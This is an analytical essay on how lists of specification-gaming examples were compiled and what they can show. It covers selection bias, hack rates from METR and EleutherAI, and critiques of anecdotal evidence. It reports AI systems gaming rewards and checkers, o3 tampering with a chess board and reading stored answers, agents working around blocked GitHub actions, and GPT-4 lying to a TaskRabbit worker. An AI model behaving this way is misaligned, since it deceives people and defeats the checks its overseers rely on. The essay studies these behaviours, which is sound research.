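# What Collections of Specification-Gaming Examples Vary, and What They Can Show

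## What are the collections of specification-gaming examples, and what are they used to show?

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's stated objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Public lists of such behaviour have been standard evidence in arguments about AI safety since 2018. The best-known example on these lists is a boat race.

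*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game doesn't score this directly. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained program instead circled in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

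The method behind this is reinforcement learning. The program, or agent, observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the training algorithm changes the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make actions that lead to more total reward more likely. The algorithm has no other information about what the task is for, including that it is a race.

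The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The true reward measures what the designer wanted and is used only to evaluate the system. In CoastRunners, the proxy is points from targets, and the true reward would be something like finishing, and finishing early. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π collects and T(π) its total true reward. In a clear case of gaming, a gaming policy π₂ gets more proxy reward than an ordinary policy π₁ but less true reward, so P(π₂) > P(π₁) while T(π₂) < T(π₁). If a typical human run counts as P = 100 and T = 1 for finishing, the circling boat has P of about 120 and T = 0.

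T usually exists only in the designer's head. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments in which T is written down as a "performance function", which is hidden from the agent and measures whether it behaved as intended. One of the environments is a miniature boat race on a three-by-three grid.

Many of the listed cases come from a different method, evolutionary search, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares to horse breeding. A computer starts with a population of candidate designs, copies them with small random changes, scores the copies, and breeds from the best. The score is called the fitness function and plays the same role as the proxy reward. For a legged robot, it might be the distance walked before a fall. In 2008, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures for jumping and scored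 them on the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over.

### How the lists came together

For years, researchers shared stories like these mostly by word of mouth, at conferences and in their own groups. One of the early written collections is Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. It includes a program that paused Tetris so it would never lose. It also includes a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as it could.

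Teachers of AI like to tell of an army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned to detect the weather or the time of day. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen collected decades of contradictory versions of the story, concluded that it probably never happened, and argued that people should use real examples instead. Gwern also thought the story illustrated the lesser danger, because a system trained on badly collected data does the intended task poorly, whereas a wrong reward makes it good at the wrong task. The page therefore ends with a list of wrong rewards, going back to a 1945 calculation of the cheapest nutritious diet that didn't require the food to be palatable.

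Several collections then appeared within a few weeks of one another. On 11 February 2018 the research group AI Impacts published *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), a page it labelled highly incomplete. Three days later, Alex Irpan of Google Brain published an essay on why deep reinforcement learning so often fails. Irpan (2018) had at first found OpenAI's boat-race post annoying, because it seemed obvious that reinforcement learning does odd things when the reward is wrong, but later needed a video to make the same point and found that the boat was the best one available. The essay also includes stories from colleagues. In one, an agent learning to navigate a room could end the episode without penalty by walking out of bounds. Because penalties inside the room were plentiful and the goal was hard to reach, the agent learned to leave at once.

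The paper by Lehman and colleagues followed in March 2018 and was published in a journal in 2020. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and printed 32 of them, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups: fitness functions that measured the wrong thing; evolution exposing and exploiting unknown bugs; solutions better than the experimenter had thought possible; and designs that converged on ones found in nature. The paper covers surprising results in general, so only the first two groups are specification gaming in the ordinary sense.

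Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged the scattered lists in April 2018 and announced the master list in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list began with 30 entries, and people could submit more through a public form. Krakovna wanted behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", a narrower criterion than Lehman's. A copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives each case a title, a one- or two-sentence description, the original source, and a credit for whoever supplied it. Those credited include Gwern, Irpan, Armstrong, Lehman and colleagues, and Catherine Olsson, another early collector. Olsson is jointly credited with supplying the case of a simulated four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back. The robot dropped the ball into a leg joint, where the ball could not fall to the ground, and wriggled across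 the floor.

Two years later, DeepMind published its own article, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which counted around 60 examples and supplied the definition that most later writers use. It also observed that whether gaming counts as a fault depends on what one is building. Finding a loophole is a good result when testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm is meant to find high-scoring behaviour, but it is a problem when the goal is to get Lego bricks stacked.

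The article then sorts the causes. One is reward shaping, which means giving small rewards on the way to a goal, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never find it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the CoastRunners targets as shaping, and point out that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", a condition from 1999 work by Andrew Ng and colleagues. Potential-based shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), such as the boat's progress along the course. Each move from s to s′ then adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor (at most 1) by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over n moves, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With γ = 1, a boat that returns to where it started therefore gets no net reward from this shaping, whereas targets that reappear reward it on every lap.

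A second cause is a criterion that the designer forgot. In a 2017 experiment by Ivaylo Popov and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to put a red Lego brick on a blue one, and part of the reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick upside down. A fuller description of the task would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the red brick to sit on the blue one. Adding these requirements would be a repair, meaning a change to the reward, the test or the simulator that is meant to stop an observed exploit.

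Designers can also train a second model on human judgements of the agent's behaviour and use it to specify the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where this also failed. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator took it for a grasp. Other agents exploited simulator bugs, like the walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid. Krakovna and colleagues end their survey with reward tampering, in which an agent changes the stored reward or the preferences of the people it serves. They give only hypothetical examples of this.

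The lists spread well beyond the field. Kotaku, a games magazine, covered Krakovna's list after a game developer shared it on Twitter. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and near-harms from AI, has an entry for the boat race and gives its timing as "post-deployment", although it happened in an internal benchmark. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses the race as a classroom exercise, with questions about its lessons for autonomous vehicles and robotics. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey of current models for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still opens with the boat, the hovering hand and the sliding walker.

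### Model, reward and environment

Arguments from these cases tend to lean on three properties of the system involved, often without naming them.

Model size is the number of adjustable parameters in the trained system. A learner for the three-by-three boat race could work with only one stored value for each combination of square and move, or at most 36 values with four possible moves. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* covers language models with 20 billion and 32 billion parameters.

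A compact reward is a proxy reward that someone wrote by hand as a short formula or rule. One hobbyist on Krakovna's list connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner and used a reward with two terms, one encouraging speed and the other discouraging hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, since it has no bumpers at the back. The brick-stacking reward is far from compact. In one version, Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for getting close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.0 for stacking it, plus further terms that varied smoothly with distance. Irpan looked at the number of terms and coefficients in one of these formulas and guessed that the design had taken "a lot" of time. A reward learned from human judgements is not compact either, because nobody wrote it as a formula.

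A narrow environment is a training setting with one task, few variations and a closed set of actions. Peter Vamplew's line-following robot of 2004 could only turn left, turn right or go forward. It was rewarded for staying on the track. When the track curved, it alternated left and right turns, which moved it backwards along the straight part, where staying on the track was easy. A present-day coding agent has a much more open environment, with many different tasks and any command it can type. Rogero describes agents that the Qwen team at Alibaba had barred from certain actions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and that looked for other commands to get around the block.

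When properties like these change together across a set of cases, they are confounded, meaning that we can't tell from the cases which one made the difference. If a system is small, has a two-term reward and operates in one room, any of the three could explain its odd behaviour.

### What people conclude from the lists

The most modest conclusion is (a), that gaming happens across many methods. Krakovna's 2018 post supports this more or less by definition, since it counts both reinforcement-learning agents that hack a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function. The spreadsheet also includes Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early-1980s program for discovering useful rules, which earned credit by inserting its own name as the author of high-value items. Gwern's diet problem involves no learning, only a solver minimising a cost. Lehman and colleagues suggest more broadly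 that surprise of this general kind may be universal in complex evolving systems.

Claim (b) is that gaming is common. Krakovna and colleagues say so in those words, citing the 60 examples as support, and Lehman and colleagues offer their anecdotes as a sign of how widespread surprising results are in practice. Irpan writes that present-day examples happen all the time, so nobody needs stories about superhuman machines to make the point, but a few lines later calls reward hacking "the exception". For Irpan, the usual failure is an agent that settles early on a mediocre habit and never gets out of it, like the simulated cheetah that learned to move along on its back. The two remarks are compatible if gaming is frequent in absolute terms but still a minority of what goes wrong. "Common" here is a practitioner's impression, not a hack rate, which is the share of attempts or outputs in which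 a system games its objective.

Safety arguments rely most on claim (c), that gaming will grow as systems become more capable. Krakovna and colleagues give a mechanism for it. When the specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may miss the intricate solution that exploits the error, and so end up closer to what the designer meant, while a strong one finds it. Correct specification therefore matters more as algorithms improve, and Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to become more challenging. Gwern makes the same argument more starkly, saying that when the reward is wrong, a better algorithm produces worse results, and that the change may be abrupt. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, predicts that AI systems will find and exploit vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems at a new speed and scale. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine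 Learning*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, makes a related prediction about deployment, that good specification will matter more as the stakes and complexity rise.

In these passages, "grow" can mean that exploits become more frequent, more sophisticated, or more harmful. Rogero distinguishes the first two, reporting that exploits have become more sophisticated as models have improved, but that results are mixed on whether more capable models game more often.

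The lists also invite the other three conclusions, though the people who compiled or discussed them mostly come close to these conclusions without adopting them. Conclusion (d) is that gaming comes from crude rewards, so richer ones would cure it. Krakovna has noted that people shown a single example tend to answer that the designer could just close that loophole, and that this answer is harder to maintain in front of fifty. OpenAI's 2016 post goes some way towards (d). In it, Clark and Amodei proposed learning from human demonstrations, since almost any human would try to finish the course; using human feedback, a very small amount of which might have stopped the circling; and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. But they added that these methods may have faults of their own, and that an inferred reward could be wrong in a new setting. A commenter under Armstrong's post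 wanted each of the system's decisions to pass up through several layers, each checking whether it was really what people wanted. Another commenter asked how anyone would know that *n* layers were enough. Krakovna and colleagues, who had the hovering hand in mind, plainly do not believe that a learned reward is a cure.

Claim (e) is that gaming belongs to toy systems. Krakovna and colleagues raise this as an objection to the simulator-bug cases, which can look amusing and irrelevant to a real world that has no simulator bugs. They reply that the bug is incidental, because the agent is exploiting a false assumption made by the designer. A traffic-routing system could likewise exploit the assumption that road infrastructure has no software flaws. Gwern objects to the tank legend partly because it makes neural networks sound like toys that fail in visible, funny ways. One commenter under Armstrong's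 post did call the cases task-specific problems of definition that arose while people were tuning algorithms, but granted that they show how things could get out of hand. A sceptic could also draw on Rogero's survey, which describes the early examples as simple ways to game simple metrics, found more or less by accident by simple algorithms, and contrasts them with the deliberate-looking cheating of 2026. On that account, the old lists and the new incidents might not be examples of the same phenomenon.

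The last reading, (f), is that simple systems with narrow objectives are the predictable ones, and therefore the safe choice. It fits poorly with (e), which treats small systems as the ones where gaming naturally occurs, but it has intuitive appeal. Gwern quotes a passage from Blay Whitby's 2012 introduction to AI which argues that training a neural network needs "a manageable and well-defined problem" and that training becomes unpredictable on open-ended problems. Whitby then tells the tank story as a warning, so the passage supports at most half of (f). Lehman and colleagues argue against the intuition. They say that people expect an algorithm to be unable to surprise its author because ordinary software is built to be predictable, but that for many programs the only way to know the outcome is to run them.

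*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) has a mathematical result that also bears on (f). It calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other, which rules out exactly the P and T pattern of the boat race. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value. Other unhackable pairs exist when the set of allowed policies is finite. The paper concludes that using rewards to specify narrow tasks is in tension with aligning AI systems with human values, which is close to the opposite of (f).

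## How did examples get onto the lists, and what was left out?

Before a case of specification gaming could reach one of the lists, someone had to notice it, remember it and pass it on. For their collection, Lehman and colleagues required that an experiment turn out significantly differently from what the experimenter expected. Noticing this could take close inspection. Krcah's pole-flipping creatures first showed up in the results as a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping, and Krcah had to watch them move to find out that it wasn't one. Most cases probably went unreported even after someone noticed them, because researchers tend to treat them as obstacles. They fix the bug and change the experiment, and by convention their papers describe only the final successful experiments. Lehman and colleagues add that reviewers often punish people who depart from this convention.

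The 32 anecdotes are from what Lehman and colleagues call a "greatest hits" collection. A story could be included only if someone who knew it saw the call for submissions, still had the details and thought it worth sending. Even then, about two-thirds of submissions were left out. This is a poor way to get a representative sample of evolutionary experiments, though that wasn't the organisers' aim.

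Krakovna's list was more open, since anyone could submit an example through a public form. Krakovna then checked whether the case met the definition and tidied up the summary. When the list had grown from 30 examples to about 50, Krakovna estimated the total time spent on it at around ten hours, which is enough to curate descriptions but not to investigate how often each behaviour occurred.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the archived copy of the spreadsheet, relied heavily on a few contributors, according to its credit column. Of its 62 entries, 12 credit Lehman and colleagues' paper, and two more list that paper as the original source. Ten credit Gwern, and four are credited only as "Anonymous form submission". Jan Leike, the first author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, supplied five. Those five are all but one of the entries in which a system fooled a learned reward or the person judging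 it; the other is the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. Without Leike's entries, a reader could easily have concluded that learned rewards are almost immune to gaming.

Publicity mattered too. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions that "the recent attention" had brought in a number of new submissions.

### What the selection removed

Krakovna's rule that entries be "clearly hacks" makes sense for a list of illustrations, because readers can see at once what went wrong in each case. But it excludes most of what you would need to estimate how often gaming happens.

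The lists leave out every run in which a flawed reward did no harm, because nobody submits them. A hand-written proxy reward P nearly always differs somewhere from the true reward T, but an agent often raises both together and never reaches the region where they diverge. Such a run is still evidence about gaming, because a loophole existed and the agent didn't exploit it.

The lists also leave out dull failures. An agent that learns nothing, or settles on a mediocre habit, isn't a useful example of gaming, although Irpan thought this was what usually went wrong. Such failures can be hard to distinguish from gaming. A robot that stands still because falling carries a penalty might be gaming the penalty, or it might just have failed to learn to walk.

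The lists also leave out gaming that nobody detected. If an exploit raised the score and the result looked reasonable, the experimenter may have published it as a success. The exploits on the lists tend to be easy to see, like vibrating against a ball or somersaulting instead of jumping. Leaving out undetected gaming makes gaming look rarer than it is, while leaving out the harmless runs makes it look more common. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't tell whether to adjust an estimate up or down.

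The spreadsheet has columns for the title, description, video, authors, source and credit, but none for how many times anyone ran the system or how many similar projects went as planned. At most, the descriptions indicate frequency with phrases like "in rare cases" or "in some rollouts". The number of entries is also a loose measure of the number of cases. One row on a hide-and-seek game describes four separate exploits, while Karl Sims' evolved creatures of 1994 and PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games, each occupy three rows.

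### The missing denominator

Let N be the number of projects in which a system could have gamed its objective, g the share in which it did, and r the share of those gaming cases that someone noticed, reported and got onto a list. The number of entries E is then

E = N × g × r.

The archived list gives only the number of entries, E = 62. If every case of gaming were reported (r = 1), 620 projects with a gaming rate of 10 percent would produce 62 entries, and so would 62,000 projects with a rate of 0.1 percent. Knowing the number of projects, N, wouldn't be enough to determine the gaming rate, because r could also vary. If 10 percent of 62,000 projects involved gaming and one in a hundred of those 6,200 cases reached the list, it would again have 62 entries.

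The same equation applies to the list's growth from 30 entries in 2018 to around 60 two years later. In those years, r almost certainly went up, since the form was new and publicity was bringing in submissions, and N probably went up as reinforcement learning became more popular. The list could have doubled even if g stayed the same or fell, so its growth doesn't show that gaming became more common.

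A second example shows how the mix of systems on a list can mislead. Suppose there are 10,000 projects with small systems, 1 percent of which involve gaming, and 100 projects with large systems, 30 percent of which do. That gives 100 cases from small systems and 30 from large ones. Small systems account for 77 percent of the cases, even though gaming is thirty times as common in projects with large systems. A reader who concludes from the 77 percent that gaming is mainly a problem of small systems has confused the share of gaming cases that involve small systems with the share of small-system projects that involve gaming. To calculate the second from the first, the reader would need to know how many projects of each kind there were.

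Reporting can also reverse the picture. Suppose people report all 30 large cases, because large systems attract attention, but only a tenth of the small ones. The list now has 10 small cases and 30 large ones, so small systems are down to 25 percent, and no system has behaved any differently. (Both versions pretend that small and large projects differ only in size, when in practice their rewards and environments differ too.)

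METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, reported the number of runs as well as the number of reward hacks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It ran OpenAI's model o3 on two collections of software and AI-research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR counted 8 reward hacks in 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7 percent) and 39 in 128 RE-Bench runs (about 30 percent). On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in all 21 runs. In a collection like Krakovna's, an exploit from HCAST and one from RE-Bench would get a row each and look equally typical of o3, although o3 hacked about forty times as often on RE-Bench.

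METR's counts for RE-Bench and HCAST aren't quite comparable, because it searched for hacks differently on each. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had revealed hacks. The full reading found many more, because many attempts at hacking fail and so don't produce a high score. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, METR had another AI model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed those by hand. The different search methods may explain some of the gap between 0.7 percent on HCAST and 30 percent on RE-Bench, although METR's own suggested explanations concern the tasks, such as the model being able to see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

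METR also tried both search methods on a single set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks, the AI monitor found two more, and the high-score search found one that the monitor missed, for a total of five. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both methods missed. The high-score search found two of the monitor's four hacks, so it seems to find about half of all hacks. Since it found three, this suggests a true total of about six. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small, and it is more likely too low than too high because both methods probably miss the same subtle cases. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

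Deciding what to count was also difficult. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers when none existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

### An attempt to produce gaming that mostly failed

The lists leave out experiments in which a system had ample opportunity to game its objective but mostly didn't. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published one such experiment. Its researchers tried to induce reward hacking in language models so that they could study how it emerges. They built about 750 coding problems and deliberately put 26 kinds of flaws in the automatic checkers. Some flaws were trivial to exploit, such as a checker that accepted any program containing a particular comment. Others were hard, such as one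 that let the submitted program alter the inputs from which the checker computed the expected answers. The problem descriptions contained hints about the flaws, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

For each answer, the researchers compared the reward from the flawed checker with the reward from a secure one. The average difference,

gap = (reward from flawed checker) − (reward from secure checker),

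should grow as a model learns to hack. They trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, mainly the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations: one attempt per problem or several with feedback, different mixtures of exploits, different training settings. The models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all", unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the training run that EleutherAI shows as an example, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were honest but buggy programs that a flawed checker had failed to catch.

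A follow-up experiment suggests that a larger Qwen model was able to hack but rarely did so unless asked. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

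EleutherAI then chose to focus on GPT-OSS because its top priority was to elicit hacking reliably. That is the obvious choice for a group that wants to test ways of detecting hacking, but it also filters the evidence long before anyone submits an example to a list. Researchers who study gaming have good reason to choose models and tasks that produce it and drop those that don't, so anyone who later counts published experiments will find gaming in most of them.

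In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen 3 4B, a smaller model in the family, learned to hack in every observed run, so the null result doesn't show that Qwen 3 models don't hack. Every problem had the same loophole, which let the model replace the function that tested its answer. The model hacked, or tried to, 0.09 percent of the time before training and hacked about 79 percent of the time afterwards. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. That would fit both results, because a model has much less to carry over when every problem has the same loophole than when there are 26 kinds, but neither experiment tests the explanation directly.

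Whether Kimi K2.5 hacks also depends on the setup. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models play a series of text games and remember earlier ones. Two of them, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, had hacking rates of zero. The other three often needed several games to discover the hack, so a shorter experiment would have found more zeros. But when Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, it reliably learned to hack. Evidently, neither a zero nor a high rate in one setup can be assumed to hold in another.

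### The critique of anecdotal evidence, and the replies

The most developed criticism of anecdotes in AI safety comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare current research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers don't want. They do not criticize the specification-gaming lists, and they cite DeepMind's 2020 article as part of a large literature on misspecified goals, which they treat as a reason to take scheming seriously. Anyone who wants to apply their criticism to the lists has to show that the lists have the same faults.

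In one of the ape researchers' famous anecdotes, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, apparently inventing a word. But her trainers had not worked out how often an apt combination would turn up by chance among all the signs she made. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace found from the recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

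Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on striking stories in scheming research. In one of the most cited, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. Summerfield and colleagues accept the use of anecdotes, but recommend that researchers who publish one also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and include control conditions.

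The point about frequency applies to the gaming lists almost unchanged, but the worry about chance applies less well. An ape's two signs may match a swan by luck, but the boat learned to circle the same lagoon, timing its turns to the targets, because it was trained on the score. Summerfield and colleagues also object to language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. This objection hardly affects the older cases, since the boat race example doesn't depend on what the program believed.

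One of the studies Summerfield and colleagues criticise is about specification gaming. In it, Bondarenko and colleagues had language models play chess against a strong program and counted how often the models hacked the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Krakovna's rule about "clearly hacks" would have excluded those moves, which is a point in its favour.

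The best defence of single cases is that one sound counterexample refutes the claim that a high score on a sensible-looking measure guarantees the intended result, regardless of how many runs are behind it. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a related objection, that anecdotes are enough when the concern is the worst case. They reply that a tennis player who calls a good serve out once could be cheating or making an honest mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would tell us which. A trained policy often does show a pattern, because it does the same thing in run after run. But a single case doesn't show whether other systems would do it too.

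Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that an existence proof gives researchers reason to worry about a threat. To decide how much to worry, and how much money and research time to spend, they need to know how often the behaviour would arise in realistic use and how much damage it would do. Mayne grants that frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources to AI safety than they misdirect. But they also risk the field's credibility, and weak measurements make it hard to tell whether any remedy is working.

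Other researchers objected more to the scope of the critique than to its principles. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, complains of being "lumped in" with weaker work, and Summerfield and colleagues had indeed singled out an experiment he led for its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote one of the criticised studies, told Transformer that the criticisms apply selectively, and that because capabilities are changing so fast, the field will keep needing quick exploratory work alongside careful experiments. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* likewise says that some of the arguments don't balance speed and rigour fairly, though it agrees that careless claims could make the research look alarmist. José Orallo, who works on AI evaluation at Cambridge, was more sympathetic to the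 critique, and wants to know how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and by what mechanism.

Many of the stories on the gaming lists are well attested. Lehman and colleagues took theirs from the scientists who had been there and checked the facts, so their collection is much better supported than the tank legend. Krakovna's list is more mixed, since one entry rests on a tweet and another on a Hacker News comment, but nearly every row links to an original source. This sourcing is good evidence that the events happened, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

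The second defence is that nobody offered the lists as surveys. Krakovna presented the master list as a resource for research and discussion, and Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve stories that were otherwise getting lost. This defence is mostly fair, but it doesn't cover the places where the compilers went further, as when Krakovna and colleagues cited their 60 examples in support of the claim that gaming is common. Lehman and colleagues were more careful in one respect, suggesting that future work could survey researchers to measure how often evolution surprises them. But such a survey would measure the rate of surprise rather than the rate of gaming. Lehman and colleagues observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, so a veteran who expects every new fitness function to be gamed might report few surprises even if gaming were common.

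## What differs from one example to the next, and what hardly differs?

We can compare only the projects that reached the lists. If they differed widely in model size, reward and environment, a reader could at least look for patterns among them.

The counts below use the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the archived copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet. This copy is undated, and its newest entry is from 2021. Its header links to a companion list on goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a system learns the wrong goal even though its specification was right. DeepMind (2022) announced a public list of such cases in October 2022, so the copy probably dates from about then or later. A longer copy has 69 entries, the newest from 2023. It circulates under the companion list's name, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, although its entries are specification gaming. It gives an intended goal and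 a misspecified goal for most entries, which makes coding easier, but the counts don't use it because it has copying errors. For instance, its entry on creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves describes a different species that ate its young.

### Coding the 62 entries

The method is the procedure that found the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralisation* labels most entries by method, and the counts here use its labels, except that Eurisko is counted separately from the genetic algorithms. The label for the World Models entry is doubtful. In that entry, an agent practised inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, and learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs disappear. The list calls this reinforcement learning, but according to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, the researchers trained the agent's controller with CMA-ES, an evolutionary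 algorithm. Moving the entry would change the split between reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms from 30 and 25 to 29 and 26.

A reward counts as hand-written if a person wrote the scoring rule, including the makers of a commercial video game. It counts as learned if the score came from a model trained on examples or from people judging the behaviour. An environment counts as narrow if the entry describes one task in one game, simulator, device or data set.

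The remaining property is where the designer's assumptions failed. An entry goes under "reward or rules" if everything worked as built and the score or the rules still favoured the wrong behaviour. It goes under "simulator or software" if the behaviour depended on a bug or a false simplification in the simulated world, and under "data or test" if the system exploited the way the experimenter fed it data or checked its output. Separate rows cover the systems that fooled a learned reward or a human judge, the circuits that used quirks of physical hardware, and one mistake in training code.

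Some entries could fit more than one category. A simulated robot arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table, but it moved the table instead. A real arm could do the same, so the entry counts as a fault in the reward or rules, but someone who thinks the programmers should have secured the table would call it a fault in the simulator. The cannibal species evolved in a world where giving birth took no energy, which counts as a false simplification. A handful of such decisions could reverse the order of the two largest groups.

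| Property | Totals for the 62 entries | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 30 reinforcement learning, 25 evolutionary search, 3 PlayFun, 2 Eurisko, 1 CycleGAN, 1 unknown | Training details |
| Date of source | 2 from the 1980s, 8 from the 1990s, 6 from the 2000s, 44 from the 2010s, 1 from 2021, 1 undated | When the behaviour occurred, if earlier |
| Domain | 25 games, 23 robots, vehicles and simulated bodies, 3 artificial-life worlds, 11 other | – |
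| Model size | Not reported for any entry | Everything |
| Form of reward | 50 hand-written, 7 learned or human, 3 inferred from recorded play, 1 mixed, 1 unknown | The full formula, in nearly all cases |
| Environment | 58 narrow, 2 broader, 2 unclear | How much the task varied in training |
| Outcome | 62 cases of gaming | Runs and projects without gaming |

The next table shows how each entry is coded for method and for the location of the fault, with the titles slightly shortened.

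| Where the fault lay | Evolutionary search | Reinforcement learning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or rules (26) | 6: Falling, Pole vaulting, Gripper, Minitaur, Program repair (sorting), Qbert (cliff) | 15: Bicycle, Block moving, Boat race, Football, Go pass, Lego stacking, Line following robot, Long legs, Overkill, Pancake, Pinball nudging, Road Runner, Roomba, Running gaits, Soccer | 5: CycleGAN, Dying to Teleport, Eurisko (authorship), Eurisko (fleet), Tetris pass |
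| Simulator or software (23) | 13: Aircraft landing, Ceiling, Clapping, Floor collisions, Self-intersection, Suffocation, Twitching, Impossible superposition, Indolent Cannibals, Qbert (million), Strategy game, Tic-tac-toe memory bomb, Walking up walls | 8: Half Cheetah, Hide-and-seek, Model-based planner, Montezuma (key), Montezuma (room), Sonic, Wall Sensor Stack, World Models | 2: Player Disappearance, Superweapons |
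| Learned reward or human judge (6) | 0 | 6: Goal classifiers, Hero, Montezuma (reward model), Pong, Private Eye, Robot hand | 0 |
| Data or test (4) | 4: Data order, Playing dead, Program repair (files), Timing attack | 0 | 0 |
| Physical hardware (2) | 2: Logic gate, Oscillator | 0 | 0 |
| Training code (1) | 0 | 1: Text generator | 0 |

### What varies

The most useful variation is in the optimisation method, because the list has many examples from both evolution and reinforcement learning, including a few that closely resemble each other. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and they grew tall and fell over, which moved them quickly while they fell. In 2018 David Ha let a reinforcement-learning agent redesign its own body, and it grew extremely long legs and fell forward onto the goal. Dharna and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that gaming isn't specific to one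 optimisation method. The pair is good evidence because both systems were simulated bodies with hand-written scores. Sims measured velocity while Ha's agent had to reach a place, but a tall falling body does well on either score.

The dates span almost four decades, but more than half of the entries (32) have sources from 2017, 2018 or 2019, the years just before and after Krakovna started collecting. The dates are those of the sources, which may have appeared later than the behavior they describe. For example, the tic-tac-toe program that made its opponents run out of memory and crash by playing absurdly distant moves is listed under 2018 because Lehman and colleagues published the story that year.

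The domains include aircraft landing, pancake flipping, mushroom classification and a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Still, 48 of the 62 entries involve games, robots, vehicles or simulated bodies.

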